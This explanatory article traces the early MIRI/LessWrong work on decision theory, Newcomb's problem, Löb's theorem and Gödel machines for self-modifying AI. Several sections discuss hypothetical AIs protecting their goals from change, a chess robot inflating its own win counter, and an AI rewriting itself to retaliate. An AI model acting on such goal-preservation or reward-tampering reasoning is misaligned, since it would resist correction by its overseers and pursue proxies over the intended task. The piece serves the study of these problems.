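# Origins of decision theory and reflective stability research in the early AI risk community

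## The Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the basics of decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have mostly studied it with humans in mind. Between about 2008 and 2014, a small group around the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the website LessWrong applied it to an artificial intelligence (AI) that can read and rewrite its own program. They asked what rule such an AI should use to make decisions, and whether it would keep its goals once it had started rewriting itself. They called an agent reflectively stable, or reflectively consistent, if it would choose to keep both its goals and its way of making decisions when it had the power to change them.

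### The people and where they wrote

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The group continued to use "Friendly AI" to mean a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. In January 2013, the Institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Institute's annual conference, and the two agreed on the name change so that people would stop confusing them (MIRI, 2013).

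Much of the early work appeared on blogs. The economist Robin Hanson launched *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, where Yudkowsky wrote until he set up LessWrong, a group blog about rationality, in February 2009. The comment threads mattered as much as the posts. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, for instance, began as a reply to a comment by Gary Drescher and became an article only because it got too long. Some of the discussion later moved to a mailing list.

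Drescher had published on decision theory in 2006, before LessWrong existed. Marcello Herreshoff, who had trained for mathematics competitions, spent summers working with Yudkowsky while studying at Stanford. Wei Dai came from cryptography. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* includes a widely circulated code library, two Microsoft patents and "b-money", a 1998 proposal for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev took part through LessWrong and the mailing list. Two important contributors came later. Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, when he attended the Institute's first research workshop in 2012. Benja Fallenstein, who has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Vienna, joined the research team in 2014, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, which spells her first name "Benya".

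Most of them were not academic philosophers. A philosopher who refereed a later paper by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published the report in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. The report called the pair "well-known figures from outside academia" and tried to explain why their account had trouble gaining traction inside it. They had read the philosophers, though. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues at length with Robert Nozick, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had shaped the academic debate in the 1960s and 1970s.

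### The belief they started from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become much smarter than people, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from within the Institute, restated the idea, saying that human-level AI may arrive this century and may lead fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

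That is a large claim, and many people rejected it. If it is right, though, a program that writes its own next version hands control to that version, which writes the one after it. If the goals shift at any step, every later version starts from the shifted goals, and by then the system may be too powerful for anyone to correct. The goals therefore have to survive every rewrite. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes Yudkowsky's aim as a theory of agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code".

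Why should this lead to decision theory, of all subjects? Because the machine itself chooses what to rewrite. Which program to run next is one more decision, and the AI makes it by whatever rule it uses for its other decisions. To know whether the goals will last, one has to know what that rule favours when the options include replacing the rule. (Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes it surprisingly hard for such a machine to trust its own reasoning at this point.)

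Dai came to the same subject from a different starting point. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* he recalls that his original motive was anthropic reasoning, the question of what to believe when one's own existence, or the number of one's copies, is part of the evidence. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* opens with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and who must judge the probability that the coin landed heads without remembering any earlier waking. That question is hard whether or not one believes in an intelligence explosion, so the interest of Dai's proposals does not depend on the Institute's forecast.

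### Expected utility

Decision theorists assign each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. The standard advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a good example of how to get this wrong. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Let passing be worth 100 to him and failing 0, and let the effort of studying cost him 10 either way:

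| | He passes | He fails |
|---|---|---|
| He studies | 90 | −10 |
| He does not study | 100 | 0 |

The student reasons that he will either pass or fail, and that studying wastes 10 in both cases, so he concludes that he should stay in bed. Decision theorists say that not studying *dominates* studying, because it does better in every column.

The mistake is to treat the columns as fixed. Suppose that he has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 50% chance if he does not. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, against 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for staying in bed. He should study. In general, for an act A and the possible states of the world S:

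EU(A) = the sum, over all S, of P(S if A) × U(A and S)

### Causal and evidential decision theory

The result of that formula depends on what "if" means in "the probability of S if A". The most convenient reading is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S and A) divided by P(A), which is how often S holds among the cases in which the agent does A. This works well for the student. But conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

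Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act. An evidential agent picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead uses a measure of what the act would bring about. A causal agent picks the act with the best expected effects, treating whatever the act does not cause as fixed. Gibbard and Harper published the distinction in 1978, building on a suggestion the philosopher Robert Stalnaker made in a 1972 letter.

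Most of the time the two rules agree. Yudkowsky's example of a case where they part is about chewing gum. Researchers find that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. Then a second team discovers a gene, CGTA, which makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. The gum itself turns out to kill the bacteria responsible. Sorted by gene, the death rates are:

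| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing is safer in both rows of the table. Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, but these are inconsistent with the table, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%. In a hypothetical population where half of people chew gum, and 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene, the overall death rate is about 85% among chewers (0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 8) and about 15% among non-chewers (0.05 × 99 + 0.95 × 11).

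Suppose an agent who has not had a genetic test, and who wants only to live, must decide whether to chew gum. An evidential agent compares 85% with 15% and abstains, because chewing would be strong evidence that she has the gene. But abstaining does not remove the gene, and if she has it, abstaining raises her risk of death from 89% to 99%. A causal agent takes this into account. Half the population carries the gene, so she puts her own chance of carrying it at 50% whether or not she chews. Chewing then gives her a 48.5% risk of death and abstaining gives her 55%, so she chews. She would make the same choice with any other estimate of her chance of carrying the gene, because chewing would still give the lower risk. This is the same as the student's reasoning about columns, and it is sound here because chewing gum does not change the gene.

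Older versions of the case use smoking, with a gene that causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky avoided that version because smoking does cause lung cancer in real life, and readers find it hard to put that aside.

Defenders of the evidential rule reply with the "tickle defence", one form of which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Presumably the gene works by making its carriers crave gum. An agent who notices this craving (the tickle) already has evidence that she carries the gene before she decides whether to chew. Among people with equally strong cravings, the choice to chew provides no further evidence about their genes, so she can chew under the evidential rule too. This seems right, but only if the agent can detect whatever the gene does to her. If the gene influenced her choice without causing a feeling she could notice, the problem would remain.

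The gum case makes the evidential rule look bad. Many people have concluded from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent faces a reliable predictor of her choices, that the causal rule is no better. Yudkowsky and Dai wanted a rule that would handle both cases.

### Policies, and wanting to decide differently

So far the chooser has picked a single act. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* starts from a more general setup, in which you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code and a string X containing all your memories and sensory data, and you must produce an output string Y. An act is a single Y, while a *policy* is a rule that fixes a Y for every X you might receive.

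Someone who will hear a forecast of rain or sunshine and then decide whether to carry an umbrella has two possible acts but four policies: always carry it, never carry it, follow the forecast, or do the opposite. With ten possible forecasts, there would be 1,024 policies. Normally it makes no difference whether she chooses the best policy before hearing the forecast or waits for it and then chooses the best act, but the interesting cases are those in which it does.

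Yudkowsky uses a money pump based on the Allais paradox to lead up to his account of what it would mean for an agent to want to change its own way of deciding. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose someone with both preferences plays a game in which the operator rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends with no prize unless the roll is 34 or less. Otherwise, the operator checks a switch at 12:05. The player gets $2,400 if the switch is at Y, or a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 if it is at X. The switch starts at Y. Before noon, the player is choosing between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the roll is 34 or less, she now prefers the certain $2,400 and pays another penny to move the switch back to Y, which leaves her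 where she started but two cents poorer.

Before noon, this player would benefit from preventing her later self from making the choice she is going to make, so her preferences are *dynamically inconsistent*. Yudkowsky generalises from this. Suppose an agent can keep her decision algorithm or replace it, and she compares these options using the algorithm she has now. If she prefers some replacement, her present algorithm is *reflectively inconsistent*, because it fails by its own standards. A human can only regret being the sort of person who decides in a certain way, but a self-modifying AI can rewrite its own program to decide differently.

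Yudkowsky himself points out two limits of the concept. He knew of no general method for computing the expected utility of a whole decision algorithm, so he could demonstrate reflective inconsistency only one problem at a time. An agent's wish to change its algorithm also doesn't always count against the agent. In his "Alphabetical Box" case, a superintelligence threatens to kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Any sensible agent that could rewrite itself to comply would do so, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is the rational way to choose. Anyone who claims that a decision rule is stable therefore has to specify the class of problems over which it is stable.

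Stability also does not guarantee good behaviour, because a stable agent can have terrible goals and keep them. The Institute needed both good goals and a design that would preserve them, and nearly all the work between 2008 and 2014 was on the design.

### Main steps, 2008–2014

- 2008: Yudkowsky writes about Newcomb's problem on *Overcoming Bias*.
- November–December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the intelligence explosion there.
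- February 2009: Yudkowsky opens LessWrong.
- 13 August 2009: Dai posts "Towards a New Decision Theory", the origin of updateless decision theory.
- August 2009: Yudkowsky outlines his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.
- 19 February 2010: Dai revises his proposal in "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy".
- 2010: The Institute publishes Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*.
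- 2010–2012: Members of the decision theory mailing list work on agents that choose by proof.
- 11–18 November 2012: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász meet for what MIRI (2013) counts as its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection.
- 30 January 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- 2013: Yudkowsky and Herreshoff circulate a draft on tiling agents.
- 2014: Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky publish their paper on robust cooperation, which MIRI includes in its list of publications.
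- 2014: Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's technical research agenda.

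## Why an AI that rewrites itself might not keep its goals

An AI that can edit its own program can also edit the part that holds its goals. Some people concluded that Friendly AI was impossible, because a powerful enough AI could remove any constraint its makers had built in. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, answered that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily have a reason to. He wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people stay alive.

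### The argument that an agent will protect its goals

In the better-known version, someone offers Gandhi, who does not want anyone to die, a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does and expects that he would murder people if he took it. He thinks that would be bad, so he refuses. The LessWrong entry *preference stability* applies the same reasoning to a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that always does whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If it rewrote itself to want something else, there would be fewer paperclips, so it does not change that part of its program.

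An agent deciding whether to change its goals judges the change by the goals it has now. Suppose its utility function is U and it could switch to another function, V. It compares how much U it expects if it keeps U with how much U it expects if it switches to V. Continuing to work for U nearly always produces the most U. After a switch, the agent might rate the results highly by V, but it doesn't use V when deciding whether to switch.

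The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a fuller version of the argument at about the same time. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, argues that a system has a strong reason to improve itself, because a more efficient algorithm would benefit it for the rest of its existence. A rewrite that slightly altered its goals would do damage for just as long, so the system also has reason to study itself before changing anything and to write its goals down explicitly. Its programmers may have left them implicit in the code, where a later rewrite could disturb them. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. A random mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious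 arsonist, could give it the goal of burning them, and it would then work against its original goal.

He doubted that designers could avoid this by forbidding self-modification. An AI without access to its own machine code could build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or write an interpreter on top of its program and modify that instead.

Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. First, an agent's utility function could refer to the memory that stores it. An agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero, for example, does best by overwriting it. Second, if the function takes up a lot of memory, an agent might delete parts it never expects to use. He thought neither case very likely. He found the third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent in a conflict may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and letting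 its enemies see the change, which gives them a reason not to attack.

How the designers specify the goal also matters. Suppose a chess robot has a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. A robot whose goal is to win games would gain nothing by changing the register. The first robot still has its original goal, but its designers meant for it to win games.

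This argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent knows what the pill does. *Preference stability* states that the agent has to understand how its code relates to what happens in the world. A less advanced agent might want to preserve its goals without knowing which rewrites would preserve them. The argument also assumes an agent that keeps its goals separate from the rest of its thinking and maximises expected utility. People are not much like that. For example, they start families knowing that it may change what they care about.

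To rely on the Gandhi argument, a designer would need to state it as a theorem about some class of programs and prove it. In a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez, Yudkowsky said he could not yet do this and gave two reasons.

### Expected utility when an agent edits its own editor

One reason was that the existing formalisms for expected utility go into infinite loops when an agent can modify the part of itself that does the modifying. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to keep its present program, p. It needs the expected utility of running p from now on, which depends on the rewrites p will later choose. But p chooses by comparing the expected utilities of the candidates, and one candidate is to keep p, so the AI would already need to know the expected utility of keeping p in order to calculate it.

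An AI can sometimes avoid this problem by reasoning backward. If it knows that Friday is its last chance to rewrite itself, it can work out the best choice for Friday, use that to find the best choice for Thursday, and so on back to today. But it would have to know today what it will conclude on Friday, perhaps after days of further thought and with a faster program, and if it could know that, it would have little need for the extra days.

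Yudkowsky had worried about a related gap for years. In October 2004, he wrote in a thread called "A difficulty with AI reflectivity" on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI that predated LessWrong. He said he had never come across a formal system for expected utility, let alone one in which a program could prove things about the value of rewriting itself. He noted that alpha-beta search, which lets chess programs skip many lines of play, can be proven to give exactly the same result as a full search to the same depth. But to justify a shortcut that is right only most of the time, a program would have to prove that the shortcut is *probably* worthwhile, and he knew of no literature on proofs of that kind.

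### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky's other reason was a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an AI adopts a new program only after proving that the program is good. The AI would benefit from knowing that whatever it proves is true. Logicians call this property of a proof system *soundness*.

Let T be the AI's proof system, and assume that T includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to encode sentences and proofs as numbers, which makes it possible to express "there is a proof of P in T" as a sentence of arithmetic. Write □P for that sentence, and write T ⊢ P when T proves P. To trust T about P is to accept □P → P, "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem is:

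If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if a theory T such as Peano arithmetic proves that a proof of P in T would guarantee P, then T already proves P. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who found a proof in Peano arithmetic of the sentence "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could turn it into a proof of the conjecture itself. T can therefore prove its own reliability only on statements that it can prove anyway.

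The proof relies on three facts about provability in T:

- (a) If T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P.
- (b) T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- (c) T ⊢ □P → □□P.

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets us construct sentences that refer to their own provability. Here we need a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P), meaning T proves that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that T ⊢ □P → P. Then every line below is a theorem of T.

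1. L → (□L → P). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → P)). Apply (a) to line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → P). Apply (b) to line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P). Apply (b) to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □L → □□L. This is (c).
6. □L → □P. Combine lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P. Combine line 6 with the assumption □P → P.
8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so L follows.
9. □L. Apply (a) to line 8.
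10. P. Combine lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to saying that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the second theorem as this limit on any sufficiently strong mathematical theory.

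Yudkowsky told Baez that he did not see how to keep a self-modifying AI from inspecting itself, finding that it could not trust its own proofs, and deleting its prover. The theorem does not force that outcome. It prevents the AI from proving that its system is sound, but it does not give the AI a proof that the system is unsound. An AI that rewrites itself only when it has a proof would therefore stay unchanged, so the more likely problem is that it would never improve.

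*AI reflection problem*, a 2011 LessWrong post prompted by a talk of Yudkowsky's, explains why one obvious way around the theorem fails. If a designer adds □P → P as an axiom for every P, with □ now meaning provability in the enlarged system, then by Löb's theorem the enlarged system proves every P, including 0 = 1.

Commenters on the post tried to get by with something weaker. For any *particular* proof, an AI can check each step and accept the conclusion, and nothing in Löb's theorem prevents this. But an AI that is about to hand control to a new version has not seen the proofs that the new version will find. It needs a guarantee that covers all of them in advance, and that is the general statement it cannot prove. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later made this into a formal result about successors, the "Löbian obstacle", in the work announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.)

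### The Gödel machine

A design for a self-rewriting AI that acts on proofs already existed. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that starts with some ordinary, mediocre method for acting in the world. Alongside this method, it runs a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which is typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The search generates candidate replacement programs together with attempted proofs about them. It stops when it has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

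utility if the machine switches to the new program at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t

The machine then checks that t has not yet passed, and at t it hands control to the new program. This program may overwrite any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, argues that a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that switching is better would not take the first small improvement it finds and miss a better one. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching and may later find a better program, so the value of not switching already includes every rewrite it would find by waiting. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that switching now beats waiting. Schmidhuber calls this the global optimality theorem.

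The machine is also designed to refuse changes to its goals, as Gandhi does. It can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful by the standards of the current one, so it would not adopt a bogus function with enormous rewards.

"Optimal" here means only that the new program is better than waiting, given these axioms and this search. A far better program may exist that the machine can never prove anything about. Schmidhuber says that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that humans could not do much in such cases either.

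He also states the theorem on the assumption that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak in general because a consistent system can prove falsehoods. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". To conclude that the switch really is better, we must assume that what the machine proves about utility is true. By Löb's theorem, the machine cannot prove this assumption in general.

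### Would it ever make a first rewrite?

Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in the 2004 thread. He thought that to adopt a new proof checker, the machine would have to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had probably misread the paper. A new prover is meant to be faster, so the machine needs to show only that the new prover proves exactly the same theorems as the old one, and Löb's theorem does not rule out such a proof.

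Yudkowsky answered that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If a machine's initial program keeps pressing a button that gives it a painful electric shock, a rewrite that doubles its speed gives it twice as many shocks. The target theorem requires higher utility, and greater speed raises utility only if what the machine does is already good. To count a faster prover as an improvement, the machine has to assume that its proofs lead to good rewrites, which again raises the question of whether it can trust itself.

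He suggested fixing this by judging changes to the checker with a separate test, which a new checker would pass if it accepted only proofs that the old one would also accept. But the machine would then have fixed parts and could no longer rewrite everything by a single standard, as Schmidhuber had claimed it could. Dai thought that a careful choice of axioms could achieve the same thing without changing the design. Yudkowsky asked which axioms, but nobody in the exchange produced them.

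Other members of the list doubted that proof should be required. Michael Roy Ames (2004) pointed out that humans accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on to the next question, while a Gödel machine needs complete proof. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in a message that Yudkowsky replied to, suggested that a system able to tolerate contradictions would escape the limits of its axioms, though he admitted this carried obvious risks.

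In the 2011 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter on *AI reflection problem* thought it more useful to set Löb's theorem aside and ask whether the Gödel machine would make even one rewrite. The optimality theorem gives a reason to doubt that it would. Suppose the search will eventually find a program worth 100 and the delay reduces its value by 5, so waiting is worth 95. A candidate worth 70 fails the test because waiting is worth more, even if the present program would earn only 50 without any rewrite. The first rewrite to pass will probably look like a single jump to something close to the best strategy.

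In simple environments the machine can go straight to the best strategy. In Schmidhuber's example, a lever gives the maximum reward each time the machine presses it, and a short proof shows that the machine should drop everything else and press the lever. The commenter noted that this doesn't produce a better prover, because the machine has nothing left to improve. In harder environments the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the axioms may be too weak to prove that it is best. The commenter could find no convincing argument in Schmidhuber's papers that the search would ever end. Another participant observed that the machine could not even provisionally adopt the RSA encryption method without a proof that it is unbreakable.

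Small steps are still possible in principle. A candidate could improve the machine slightly and leave the search running, so that the machine still finds the program worth 100 later. Schmidhuber expects cases like this to be easy, and says that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may provably be worthwhile. But the benefit of a faster search comes from the rewrites it will find later, and the machine has to show that those rewrites will be good before it knows what they are, which is the electric-shock problem again. The doubts of 2004 and 2011 are therefore connected, because the optimality theorem rules out small steps that end the search, and Löb's theorem makes it hard to justify the ones that continue it.

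The commenter then asked why anyone would want a machine that can rewrite all of itself. A fixed program, M, could search for proofs and use them to improve a second program, O, which acts in the world. M never changes, so it never has to prove that a new version of itself is trustworthy. M can make O self-modifying if necessary. The design's weakness is that M treats programs as if they existed outside the physical world. In practice, O might destroy the hardware that M runs on, perhaps while mining for materials. Someone replied that if M had to account for what O might do to it, M would have to reason about itself after all.

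Nobody settled the matter in that thread. Three years later, *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that agents much like Gödel machines can justify minor changes to themselves under certain assumptions about the external world.

### From self-modification to decision theory

The Gandhi argument is about an agent's goals, but the same reasoning can favour changing its *rule for making decisions*. An agent whose rule fails by its own standards has a reason to replace the rule, even if it wants to keep its goals.

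In Shulman's revenge case, for example, an enemy can read an AI's program and would gain 50 by attacking, while the AI would lose 100. If the AI retaliated, it would lose another 10 and the enemy would lose 200. The AI uses a causal rule, so it considers only the future effects of its actions. After an attack, it would not retaliate, because it would just lose 10 more. The enemy sees this in the code and attacks, leaving the AI at −100. But suppose that, before any attack, the AI considers rewriting itself into a program that always retaliates. The enemy would then expect to lose 150 overall and would not attack, leaving the AI at 0. By its own goals and rule, the AI should therefore rewrite itself.

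Omohundro suggests that an AI could make a threat of retaliation believable by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function. The AI would then be changing its goals because its decision rule gave it no other way to make the threat believable. An AI whose rule already allowed it to carry out a useful policy of retaliation would not need to change its goals. So whether an AI keeps its goals can depend on how it makes decisions.

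This is why the group looked for a decision rule that an AI would choose to keep. Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box shows that no rule could pass this test in every conceivable situation, but an enemy who reads the AI's program is a less artificial case. The enemy cares about what the AI would do, regardless of how it reasons. Newcomb's problem is of the same type, because the predictor's forecast determines what the agent can win.

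Löb's theorem poses a problem even for a rule that passes this test. An AI might have no wish to change how it decides and still be unable to prove that a faster version of itself, using the same rule, would be safe to run.

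## Newcomb's problem and the rule that rational agents should win

The physicist William Newcomb devised this problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky's version, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of a person and flies away. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only box B. Before leaving, Omega put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box. In 100 earlier games, Omega was right every time.

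Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Nearly all found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. Newcomb himself would have taken only box B. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), co-written by Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, gives his reason as "why fight a God-like being?"

### The two calculations

The possible results are:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
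|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let one dollar be worth one unit of utility, and suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and about people who take both. An evidential agent uses the probability that box B is full given her choice, which is 99% if she takes only box B and 1% if she takes both. Her expected utilities are:

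- Only box B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So she takes only box B. Omega does not have to be anywhere near this good for her to do so. If it is right with probability p, she prefers one box whenever

1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 0.5005. A forecaster with an accuracy just above 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss, is enough.

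A causal agent treats the contents of box B as fixed. If she thinks it is full with probability q, then taking only box B is worth 1,000,000q to her, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she takes both whatever q is. If she already expects to do this, and therefore puts q at 1%, she values taking both at 11,000, exactly as the evidential agent does. But the evidential agent values taking only box B at 990,000, while the causal agent values it at 10,000, because she thinks the box is probably empty and that leaving box A behind would not fill it.

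The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. If box B is full, taking both gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gives her $1,000 instead of nothing. Her choice cannot change what is in the box, so she gains $1,000 by taking both. A friend who could see inside box B would tell her to take both, whatever he saw. The student in the exam example reasoned the same way and was wrong only because studying would have changed his chance of passing.

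Making Omega more reliable does not weaken this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel's view that it holds even if the prediction is certain to be right. Someone who takes one box and finds $1 million in it would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

Some evidential theorists also take both boxes. Ellery Eells applied the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. If Omega bases its forecast on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so under the evidential rule she should take the extra $1,000. As with the gum, this works only if she can observe what Omega relied on.

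### Predicting a program

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disagrees with philosophers who thought the problem could never arise. It describes a facility where a predictor examines each participant, and perhaps knows some of the participant's history, before filling the boxes.

Omega can predict what a computer program will choose by running a copy of it, if Omega has the source code and knows what input the program will receive. The original will choose the same thing as the copy unless it uses a source of randomness that Omega cannot reproduce. An AI whose code other people or AIs can read might therefore face predictors regularly.

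Yudkowsky discussed this case in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, posted on 31 January 2008. He pointed out that even causal decision theorists think you should commit to taking one box if you can do so before Omega examines you, because the commitment causes Omega to fill the box. An AI that can edit its own code can easily make such a commitment.

Suppose a causal AI expects Omega to read its code tomorrow. It expects to get $11,000 if it stays as it is and $990,000 if it rewrites itself to take one box. By its own standards it should rewrite itself, so the causal rule is reflectively inconsistent on this problem.

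A causal AI would not rewrite itself to take one box against every predictor. Suppose it first considers the problem at noon. If Omega read its code at eleven, box B is already full or empty, and rewriting itself to take one box would only lose it $1,000. The AI would therefore turn itself into a program that takes one box if Omega reads its code after noon and both boxes if Omega read it before. This rule is odd because the two situations may otherwise be identical.

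The AI also may not know in advance exactly which problems it will face. It would then need a disposition that does well on problems of this kind in general. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could specify such a disposition formally, and claimed that he had already worked out how. But he wrote slowly, and the theory would have needed a small book, so he had shelved it unless somebody would accept it as a PhD thesis. He knew the common complaint that verbal arguments for taking one box are easy to find and that the hard part is a coherent theory that does not give absurd answers elsewhere. Readers in 2008 had to take his word that he had one. (He outlined timeless decision theory the following year.)

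### Winning, and envying other people's choices

The post explains that he wanted a new theory mainly because "rational agents should WIN". By winning he meant getting whatever you value, so someone who values other people's happiness wins by making them happy. If people who take one box predictably leave with a million dollars, and people who take both leave with a thousand, he did not see how taking both could be the rational choice. He suggested looking at which agents leave with the most money, working out a theory of which agents these tend to be, and using that theory to decide what counts as reasonable.

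A causal theorist might object that you can take one box only if you hold the absurd belief that your choice affects what is in it. Yudkowsky replied that you can just take the box without believing that.

He also asked whether a person facing the boxes would spend an extra hour looking for an argument that taking one box is rational, if she was confident of finding one. He found this a strange position, because people normally deliberate to find out which option is best, not to find an excuse for one they already wish they could take. A committed two-boxer can reply that Omega has already left and an hour of thought will not put money in the box.

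Yudkowsky's other main argument was a response to James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory. In Joyce's version of the problem, a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. He tells you that on Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Rachel accepts the offer, while Irene refuses it and turns out to be rich.

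Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Joyce thinks Rachel can say yes and still have been right to take the $1,000. Rachel's account was empty, so she was choosing between $1,000 and nothing, and she took the $1,000. Irene already had a million, so she was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and she took the smaller amount. Rachel wishes she had had Irene's options, but she would still have taken the extra $1,000.

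Yudkowsky answered that a rational person should never envy somebody else's "mere choices", and his advice was to "just do the act you envy". You might reasonably envy a person's genes if Omega gave money to people with those genes. But the psychologist cared only about whether Irene would refuse the offer, not about her genes or how she reasoned, and Rachel could have refused it too.

Joyce and Yudkowsky disagree about whether Rachel ever had a chance of getting the million. Joyce looks at what she could have done on Monday, when the account was already empty. Yudkowsky thinks if Rachel had been going to refuse, the psychologist would almost certainly have predicted it. Both are right about the facts of the story, so the argument about envy persuades only someone who already thinks the second fact should guide Rachel's choice. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the post was not a conclusive criticism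 of causal decision theory.

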